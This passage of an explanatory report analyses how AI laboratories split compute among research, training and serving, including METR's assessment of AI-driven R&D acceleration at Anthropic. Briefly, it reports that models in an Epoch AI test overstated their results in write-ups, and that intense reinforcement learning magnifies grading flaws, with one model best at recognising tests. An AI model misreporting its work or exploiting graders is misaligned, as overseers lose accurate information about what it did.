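| Round | Ideas tested | FLOP per test | Cost per test | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 10^20 | $160 | $160,000 |
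| Medium | 50 | 10^22 | $16,000 | $800,000 |
| Large | 5 | 10^24 | $1.6 million | $8 million |

The five large tests take 89 percent of the budget. A rival with a tenth of that budget could run all the small tests and nearly all the medium ones, but none of the large ones. It would have about as many promising ideas as the richer laboratory, but would know much less about which ones work at scale.

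That knowledge matters because multipliers change with scale. If the two methods in the previous section's example, with exponents of 0.15 and 0.18, performed equally well at 10^21 FLOP, the new one would need about 47 percent more compute than the old one in the small round, but about a third less in the medium round and two thirds less in the large. Large tests also reveal methods whose advantage shrinks with scale, as Muon's over Adam did.

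A laboratory also learns from its failed experiments, which it rarely publishes. A competitor can copy a finished method without repeating those failures, so knowing about them gives the original laboratory little advantage at first. The advantage comes when both laboratories try to improve the method, because the competitor has to spend compute testing obvious variations that the original laboratory already knows don't work.

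Having little compute may help research in some ways. Epoch AI notes that it pushes developers towards risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, whereas a laboratory with enormous training runs may prefer a method it trusts. DeepSeek, for instance, devised a form of attention with a much smaller KV cache, and a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's attempts with one another instead of training a second network to evaluate them. But Epoch AI thinks that, on balance, having more compute is the greater advantage. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models built on the Transformer all came from Google and OpenAI.

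This list of inventions doesn't show how much came from compute and how much from talent, because the companies with the most chips can also hire the people they want. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Working out what compute contributes requires knowing how compute and talent combine.

### A model of labour and compute

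Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a simple one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the staff work. A fourfold increase means everyone thinks, writes, codes and holds meetings four times as fast, which is worth much more than hiring three extra people for each existing one. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress.

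| Labour | Research compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1× | 2.1× |
| 1× | 4× | 1.9× |
| 4× | 4× | 4× |
| 10× | 1× | 3.5× |

Researchers who work faster but get no extra chips soon spend their time waiting for results. A laboratory that quadruples its research compute without its staff working faster makes less than twice as much progress.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Quadrupling the labour, which makes algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast, therefore makes overall progress only about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling the pace of overall progress takes about 5.3 times the labour.

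The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, not measurements. Redwood Research also calls it somewhat plausible that the exponents are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. If the labour exponent is 0.7, quadrupling labour gives 2.6 times the algorithmic progress, and a laboratory would need 3.7 times the labour to double overall progress. If it is 0.3, quadrupling labour gives 1.5 times the algorithmic progress, and doubling overall progress would take 21 times the labour.

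### Complements and substitutes

The formula also fixes how easily one input can replace the other, which may matter more than the exponents. Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if either will do. Kwa (2026), in a note written at METR, gives left and right shoes as an example of complements, and butter and margarine as an example of substitutes.

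Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. Greenblatt's formula, a type known as Cobb–Douglas, has σ = 1. A more general formula, CES (constant elasticity of substitution), allows other values. With L for labour and C for research compute, both relative to their starting levels:

rate of progress = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

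If research compute stays fixed and labour grows, the formula gives:

| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.1× | 13× |
| 2 | 2.4× | 35× |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.7× | 55× |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise the rate of progress above 2.2 times its old level, because experiments become the limiting factor. At σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in labour would transform the field. But a fourfold increase would multiply the rate of progress by 1.7 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, a difference well within the error of any estimate so far. Today's speed-ups are therefore weak evidence about whether a shortage of chips would hold back a laboratory with vastly more AI labour.

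Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by fitting CES formulas to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline estimate, labour and compute were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, which increases the compute needed for a realistic test, the two became complements. Four companies over ten years don't provide much data, and labour and compute mostly grew together, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish.

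In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. The estimate assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. For overall progress to double with no extra growth in training compute, compute multipliers would have to improve two to three times as fast. Labour would have to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra thinks that sustaining the new pace for several months might take a tenfold speed-up.

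| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5× |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, according to Redwood Research | about 8× |
| Cotra | 4–9× at first, perhaps 10× later |
| Anthropic, in its April 2026 document on Mythos Preview | about 40×, on one reading |

Anthropic's figure is an outlier, and it may not measure the same thing. In a survey, staff put the productivity gain at four times, and the company wrote that doubling overall progress would need a gain about ten times larger. If everyone did work four times as fast, the figure would imply a labour exponent of only about 0.25. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this, and Greenblatt's guess for the speed-up at the time was about 1.55. Staff were probably giving a general impression of usefulness, which can't be used to calculate how much compute limits research.

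Kwa tried to avoid relying on surveys by starting from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the rest, Cobb–Douglas gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8, for their work as a whole. With Greenblatt's exponent, that becomes 1.8 times the algorithmic progress. The figure of 2.8 barely changes for any plausible σ between coding and other work. But this σ describes how a researcher's own tasks combine, and it isn't evidence about how researchers combine with chips.

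Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people use it to generate tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central guess, after considering such problems, is about 2.5, though Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's staff had a much closer look between August and October 2026, when they spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Their findings are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the report.

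METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 percent interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

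That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other laboratories' models, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

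The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain the scores by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the pace before or after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The models released internally since Mythos Preview make that explanation hard to defend.

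METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR gave other causes a larger role in late 2025. AI mostly helped by supporting human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that it soon might.

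Greenblatt's model shows how much faster researchers would have to work to produce this effect. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If one third of progress comes from larger training runs, and these keep growing at their usual rate, algorithms must improve about 2.1 times as fast. Researchers would then have to work 3.8 times as fast if research compute stays on its previous growth path, but only 2.1 times as fast if it rises in step with labour.

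### Did AI or the compute budget do it?

METR and Karthik Tadepalli disagree about whether research compute did rise in step. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because each chip is worth more when more good experiments are waiting to run.

In Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes researchers twice as productive, another chip-hour of experiments becomes worth more than it costs. The laboratory then adds research compute until the gain from the last chip-hour again equals its cost. If every additional chip-hour costs the same, this happens when research compute has also doubled. AI alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), and the extra compute alone 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). Together they make it twice as fast. On a logarithmic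 scale, AI accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, splits METR's 80 percent for Anthropic in these proportions, attributing 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to research compute. The remaining 20 percent is due to other causes.

Most of this depends on the assumption that additional compute has a constant marginal cost. It probably didn't in 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for compute bought at short notice. Chips moved over from serving customers have a rising cost too, because the company would give up its least profitable uses first and more valuable ones later. If the cost of another chip-hour rises with the amount of research compute, the laboratory adds less of it, and AI's share of the joint gain goes up:

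| Change in marginal cost each time research compute doubles | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 64% |

These shares are based on Greenblatt's exponents and attribute 20 percent of the acceleration to other causes. AI's share of the total acceleration exceeds one half if marginal cost rises by more than about 15 percent with each doubling, so Tadepalli's headline figure of less than 50 percent is fragile. His broader claim that research compute accounts for a good part of the acceleration holds even if marginal cost rises much more steeply.

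Barlark reports two replies that Tadepalli makes to such objections. The first is that if labour and compute are complements, as Anthropic researchers' comments suggest, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. The second is that a slow reallocation of chips can't easily justify METR's figure. For AI's share of the joint gain to reach 80 percent, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, even though frontier laboratories think about how to use compute more than they think about most other decisions.

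A more basic difficulty for Tadepalli is that Anthropic's compute was growing quickly before the acceleration began. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If research compute grew steadily with the rest, that growth was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress by helping to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. To explain an acceleration, research compute must have grown faster than before, either because total compute did or because research took a larger share.

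Public figures don't show whether research's share of compute is changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, but only at one point in time. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

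METR's statements about compute are consistent with Tadepalli's explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute. It also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute to slow Anthropic over the next twelve months. Barlark reports that Tadepalli takes this to mean Anthropic can simply buy or reassign more chips. One researcher METR interviewed said that only ideas and compute held them back now, not code. That is compatible with METR's forecast if the laboratory is short of compute today but expects its supply to keep growing.

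METR may also have accounted for research compute using evidence it couldn't publish. It saw data on training compute in several stages of development, and its reasons for the 80 percent figure are redacted. On the public evidence, AI was probably the largest cause of the acceleration, with a share between Tadepalli's estimate of 44 percent and METR's of 80 percent.

How much of the gain AI caused also depends on the comparison. If AI made the extra experiments worth running, neither gain would have happened without it, and AI could reasonably get credit for both. But a laboratory with the same AI tools and a fixed research budget would have received only AI's direct contribution. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to buy chips and for a government considering limits on research compute. Tadepalli thinks the argument favours such limits.

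### Can models supply the ideas?

If writing code no longer slows researchers down, progress at a laboratory with plenty of chips depends on the quality of its ideas. Epoch AI tested whether models could supply those ideas in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It gave the models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

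Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are better evidence of whether a model can rebuild a known idea than of whether it can come up with a new one.

The test suggests that running experiments is not enough without a good sense of which ones to run. This fits METR's finding that AI sped up Anthropic's researchers but had not yet made major contributions alone. But the test covers only one method, and its budget of a few thousand dollars wouldn't pay for even one of the medium-sized tests in the invented programme above. A model that came up with a method that works only at scale could not have found out that it worked.

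Compute is also no less important when ideas are weak, because a laboratory has to test more of them to find one that works. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas passes a $16,000 test. Each success costs an average of $160,000 in compute. If a model can produce ideas for almost nothing but only one in fifty passes, each success costs $800,000. A laboratory that uses such a model saves on labour but spends five times as much on compute for each discovery. Better judgement about which ideas to test would reduce that cost, as cheaper chips would.

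Compute can also supply research labour, since AI systems that do research run on the same hardware as their experiments. Epoch AI expects this to help the laboratories with the most chips, which can run more copies of the best models on their own research than competitors can. In Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory whose research was done entirely by AI could double both its labour and its compute for experiments by doubling its chips, which would double its rate of progress. With a fixed human staff, doubling the chips would raise that rate by 37 percent.

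## Dividing limited compute between training, research and customers

A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can speed up its research only by taking chips from a training run or from its customers. The economic rule for such choices is to move compute from one use to another until the last unit earns the same in every use. If V is the total value of everything the laboratory does, and T, R and S are the compute it gives to training, research and serving, the best split satisfies

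∂V/∂T = ∂V/∂R = ∂V/∂S

If another chip-hour of experiments is worth $5 and another chip-hour of serving brings in $3, the researchers should get more chips. They run their best experiments first, so each extra chip-hour is worth less than the one before, and the $2 gap closes.

Average revenue can overstate what an additional chip would earn. Serving customers may bring in $10 per chip-hour on average while the last chips assigned to it bring in almost nothing, because they handle requests from free users or subscribers who have already paid a flat fee. The laboratory can also rent chips out. If another company will pay $3 an hour for a chip, the laboratory would do better to rent it out than to use it for a job worth less than that.

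Nobody can apply the rule exactly, partly because the three uses of compute earn money at different times. Serving customers earns money the same day. A training run earns money only after the model is released, and only until a better model replaces it. Experiments earn money through later training runs that use their results. A laboratory that discounts the future by 5 percent a month should value a dollar it expects in a year at 56 cents today. A laboratory that expects a rival to overtake it sooner should value that dollar at less.

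The value of research is also very uncertain. Suppose a laboratory plans a $500 million training run, and a $10 million research programme might find a method with a compute multiplier of 1.3. Success would save about $115 million, so the programme is worth running if its chance of success is above 9 percent. But few research managers can tell a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent one. If the method would also help with a second run of the same size, the threshold halves.

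A laboratory can't decide how to use each chip separately. Training a better model makes every chip that serves customers more valuable, because customers pay more for the model's answers. A large training run also needs all its chips at the same time for weeks.

### A smaller model, trained for longer

The trade between training and serving is the easiest to calculate. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added serving to the usual count of training operations:

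lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

N and D are again the parameters and training tokens, and S is the number of tokens the model processes for customers, including prompts and answers. Serving takes only two operations per parameter for each token because the model no longer has to learn from the text. Sardana and colleagues looked for the N and D that reach a chosen loss with the least lifetime compute.

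Two models that the 2022 scaling law rates as equally good show how this works:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 35 billion | 17.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.36 trillion | 5.2 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.106 | 0.134 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.937 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.96 × 10^23 | 5.46 × 10^23 |
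| FLOP per served token | 7.0 × 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^10 |

The smaller model takes 10 percent more compute to train, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and saves 3.5 × 10^10 FLOP on every token it serves. Dividing the first number by the second gives a break-even point of about 1.4 trillion served tokens. (Rounding in the training tokens matters a little, and a more exact match of the losses gives 1.5 trillion.)

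A developer must choose a model's size before it knows how much customers will use it. The smaller model wastes about 6 percent of lifetime compute if customers use only half a trillion tokens, but saves 25 percent if they use 10 trillion.

Counting operations probably understates the smaller model's advantage, because chips work less efficiently when generating text than when training. If training runs at 35 percent utilisation and serving at 10 percent, an operation in serving takes 3.5 times as much chip time, and the smaller model saves chip time overall after about 0.4 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues also assume that equally good models attract equal demand, but they note that a smaller one may attract more because it can answer faster.

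The choice of scaling law matters much more. The example relies on the 2022 coefficients, which later researchers corrected, and Sardana's team fitted its own set to its own models. Asking each formula how much text the 17.5-billion-parameter model needs in order to match the larger one gives very different answers:

| Coefficients | Training tokens needed | Training compute, relative to the larger model | Break-even point (served tokens) |
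|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 5.2 trillion | 1.1× | 1.4 trillion |
| Corrected in 2024 | 12.5 trillion | 2.6× | 23 trillion |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 17 trillion | 3.7× | 38 trillion |

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. The larger model's ratio of 67 tokens per parameter is close to ideal under the 2022 coefficients but well above the ideal under the corrected ones, so halving its size takes much more extra compute under the corrected ones. A developer that starts from the corrected optimum for the same loss, with 62 billion parameters and 1.15 trillion tokens, can halve the model with 26 percent more training compute and recover that extra compute after serving 1.8 trillion tokens.

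A company with a huge audience would reach all of these break-even points quickly. A billion users who each use 1,000 tokens a day would reach 1.4 trillion tokens in a day and a half and 38 trillion in just over five weeks. A small developer with a million such users would need about four years to reach the first figure, by which time its model would be obsolete. The best model for a given level of quality therefore depends on how much its developer expects it to be used.

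### How far overtraining can go

Researchers use "overtraining" to mean training a model on more text than would give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers do this deliberately to get a model that needs less compute to run.

Overtraining would be risky if its effects were unpredictable. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested how predictable they are in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against training compute, models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters fell on a straight line, and the lines for different ratios were nearly parallel. A given degree of overtraining therefore raises the compute needed to reach a given loss by about the same factor at every scale.

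They then fitted a formula to five small models, only one of which they had overtrained. The formula accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, which is 640 tokens per parameter, or 32 times the usual 20. Training that model took about 300 times as much compute as training the five small ones together.

Their formula assumes that the exponents for model size and data are equal. With that assumption, an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter and the corrected exponent of 0.178 for compute, the price of a smaller model looks like this:

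| Tokens per parameter | Training compute for the same loss | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1× | 1× |
| 80 | 1.2× | 0.54× |
| 200 | 1.6× | 0.40× |
| 640 | 2.7× | 0.29× |
| 2,000 | 5.5× | 0.23× |

The first step is a good trade, since a fifth more training compute nearly halves the compute needed for serving. The last step doubles training compute to make the model only a fifth smaller. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, is near the bottom of the table. Training on that many tokens can still make sense for a model that must fit on a small machine.

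The bottom rows are probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling throughout that range. But only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. Formulas fitted to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra text would help, and no version of the formula fitted the smallest model's long runs well. A developer planning a heavily overtrained model therefore needs test runs at similarly high ratios.

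### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

Within a training budget, pretraining competes with reinforcement learning, and the two have differently shaped returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves, R, as the compute for reinforcement learning, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

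R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91 percent of the gain at ten times C_mid and 99 percent at a hundred times. The second tenfold increase closes about nine tenths of the remaining gap, but that gap is only 9 percent of the possible gain.

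The ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. To improve much further, a laboratory that gets close to it has to find a better base model, harder problems or a better method. In the same experiments, using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Penalties for long answers and the order of the problems mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that relies on short experiments can choose the wrong method.

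The longest test used a model with 8 billion parameters. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and closely predicted the next 50,000. This helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but the team extrapolated only twofold, far less than OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's loss.

Longer extrapolations exist for game-playing programs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score didn't improve smoothly enough to extrapolate, so they compared agents on the same game levels, counted whichever did better as the winner, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. Ten times the compute added about 224 points in Craftax, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the weaker agent 78 percent of the time. The trend held up to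 100 times the compute used in the fit.

Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every task. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, so what it has already learned affects what it sees next. Over part of the compute range tested in Craftax, the best model size fell as compute increased. They link this to interference between skills, where getting good at one thing keeps the agent from practising another. A language model trained on thousands of different tasks could have the same problem, though their experiments don't test that.

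Splitting a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning is a harder question, because a laboratory has to vary both. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during it. A billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics.

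Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other, and using all the compute on either is a mistake. When compute was limited, the chess models benefited most from more pretraining, because a weak player seldom solves a puzzle and so gets few rewards to learn from. As compute grew, the best share to use on reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. A frontier laboratory shouldn't rely on those percentages, since its runs use millions of times as much compute, but the reason for the rise probably still applies.

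A laboratory must also divide its reinforcement learning budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats model size, the number and length of the model's attempts, and the number of updates as parts of one allocation problem. It also counts the compute used for grading, which can be large when another model is the grader.

### What the loss curve leaves out

Reinforcement learning can improve a model more than lowering its pretraining loss does. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to serve. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for it, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service in July 2025, less than five months after release. In hindsight, OpenAI would have given customers a better model at a lower price by using the compute for reinforcement learning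 on a smaller base model, though it may have learned things from the larger one that it needed for later models.

thezvi concludes from the loss figures that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (the stages after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. For open-weight models the split looks more even. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good bases, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the improvement (the 95 percent interval is 35 to 75 percent) would therefore have happened without better pretraining.

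Ivanov doubts whether this result transfers to closed models, especially if a cap on loss left developers with no other way to improve. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since newer models may reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI found that the capability frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason, but this doesn't isolate the effect either. Comparing returns per unit of compute would require knowing how much compute each model used in training and during the test, and laboratories publish neither.

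Moving compute towards reinforcement learning may also make models less safe. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that intense optimisation magnifies any flaw in how a task is graded, and Anthropic runs thousands of such tasks. In Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, four models released around the same time misbehaved less the stronger their pretraining was, scoring from 3.19 (Haiku 5.5) down to 2.67 (Fable 5.2). Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising when it was being tested.

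### Thinking longer instead of training more

A laboratory can also improve answers after training by letting the model write out more reasoning or try a problem several times. These methods use extra compute on every request, whereas the compute used for training does not depend on how many people use the model.

Suppose a laboratory wants to improve on the 17.5-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. It could have the model write 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 500, or train a successor with ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data. Assume both give the same improvement, as Ho and Berg's estimate for the first reasoning models roughly suggests.

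The successor takes an extra 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, because it is 3.2 times as large, about 4 × 10^13 more FLOP for each short answer. Longer thinking adds 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP to each answer but nothing to training, so it uses less total compute up to about 17 billion answers. A popular chatbot could pass that number within days, whereas a tool for research mathematicians might never reach it. A laboratory with both kinds of customer should train enough to answer common questions quickly and save long thinking for hard ones.

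This calculation favors thinking in one respect, because it omits the compute for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use its extra tokens well. But a laboratory can wait to see demand before deciding how long a model thinks, while it has to commit to a training run months earlier.

Trying a problem several times is easier to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

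1 − (1 − p)^k

A model half the size can make two attempts with the compute a larger model uses for one. If the larger model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the smaller one 20 percent, at least one of the smaller model's two attempts succeeds 36 percent of the time, which beats the larger model. If the smaller model succeeded only 14 percent of the time, two attempts would reach just 26 percent. These figures assume the smaller model is equally likely to solve every problem. If it instead solves half the problems 40 percent of the time and the rest never, its average is still 20 percent, but two attempts reach only 32 percent.

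*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines this reasoning with the 2022 scaling law to choose a model's size, training data and number of attempts together. The researchers fitted two versions of the combined law to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. Under both versions, the optimal models were far smaller and more overtrained than under the 2022 rule. To test the forecasts, the researchers trained such models, which did better than conventionally trained ones on the same serving budget. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on examples, although overtrained models were harder to fine-tune.

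The researchers used eight fairly easy tests and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. That standard suits programming, where software can run each attempt and keep one that works, but it is much less suitable for a legal question, because someone still has to recognise the right answer among seventy.

The case for reinforcement learning also depends on how many times a model will attempt each problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. It also reduced the average number of strategies one model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. When training suppressed the only strategy that worked, more attempts hardly helped.

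On BoxNet, a planning task that the model rarely solved before reinforcement learning, the training raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. In the chess experiments, however, more reinforcement learning barely improved larger models' success rate within 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often helped more. A laboratory that sells single answers should therefore put a larger share of its compute into reinforcement learning than one that searches through thousands of attempts for a new proof or a faster program.

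### When the chips run out

OpenAI's releases in 2025 made the conflict between these uses public. When GPT-4.5 came out in February, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI was out of GPUs, so at first only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan got the model. A month later a new image generator was so popular that the company temporarily limited its use, and Altman told customers to expect delays to new releases. In August he told reporters that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity.

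That same month, after demand for GPT-5 exceeded supply, Altman published an order of priority. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by existing commitments to developers, a better free service and, last, new demand from developers. Putting free users ahead of new paying developers makes more sense if OpenAI expected free users to become valuable later, through subscriptions, advertising or habit, than if it cared only about immediate revenue.

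In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly usage limits, starting at the end of August, that it expected to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. It said one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computation on a $200 plan. Under a flat fee, each additional request from a heavy user takes up chip time but brings in no revenue, so the allocation rule favours a limit even when the average subscriber is profitable.

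Research teams compete for chips with products and with one another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast in 2025 that deciding who gets GPUs involved "pain and suffering". According to Business Insider, senior executives split OpenAI's compute between research and products, and the chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share. These decisions rest on judgement because unfinished experiments have no market price.

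When rivals rent computing capacity to each other, they set a price for it. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to rent capacity from Google, although ChatGPT competes with Google's search engine and with Gemini. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, income that SpaceX would give up by keeping the capacity for its own models. If the chips are equally suitable for training Grok, keeping them for that purpose makes sense only if the training is worth at least as much to SpaceX as the rent. In principle, the rent should also compensate SpaceX for strengthening a competitor. But if Anthropic could have found the chips elsewhere, refusing would have done little to protect SpaceX.

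Labs may delay training for reasons other than a shortage of chips. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Such a delay leaves the company with more chips for its other work.

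## Budgets, long contracts and errors of forecast

A laboratory that postpones a training run, as Anthropic decided to do in November 2026, saves little money at first, because it has already committed to paying for the chips. Laboratories make these commitments, which now run to hundreds of billions of dollars, long before they know how many customers they will have or how much compute their methods will need.

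### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

According to Josh You of Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI probably still spends more. Greg Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and had costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, attributes these figures to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public.

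More is known about Anthropic because it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, followed by amendments. The revenue and operating results below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The compute shares come from TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the filing, and the margins come from Nolan.

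| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.71 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

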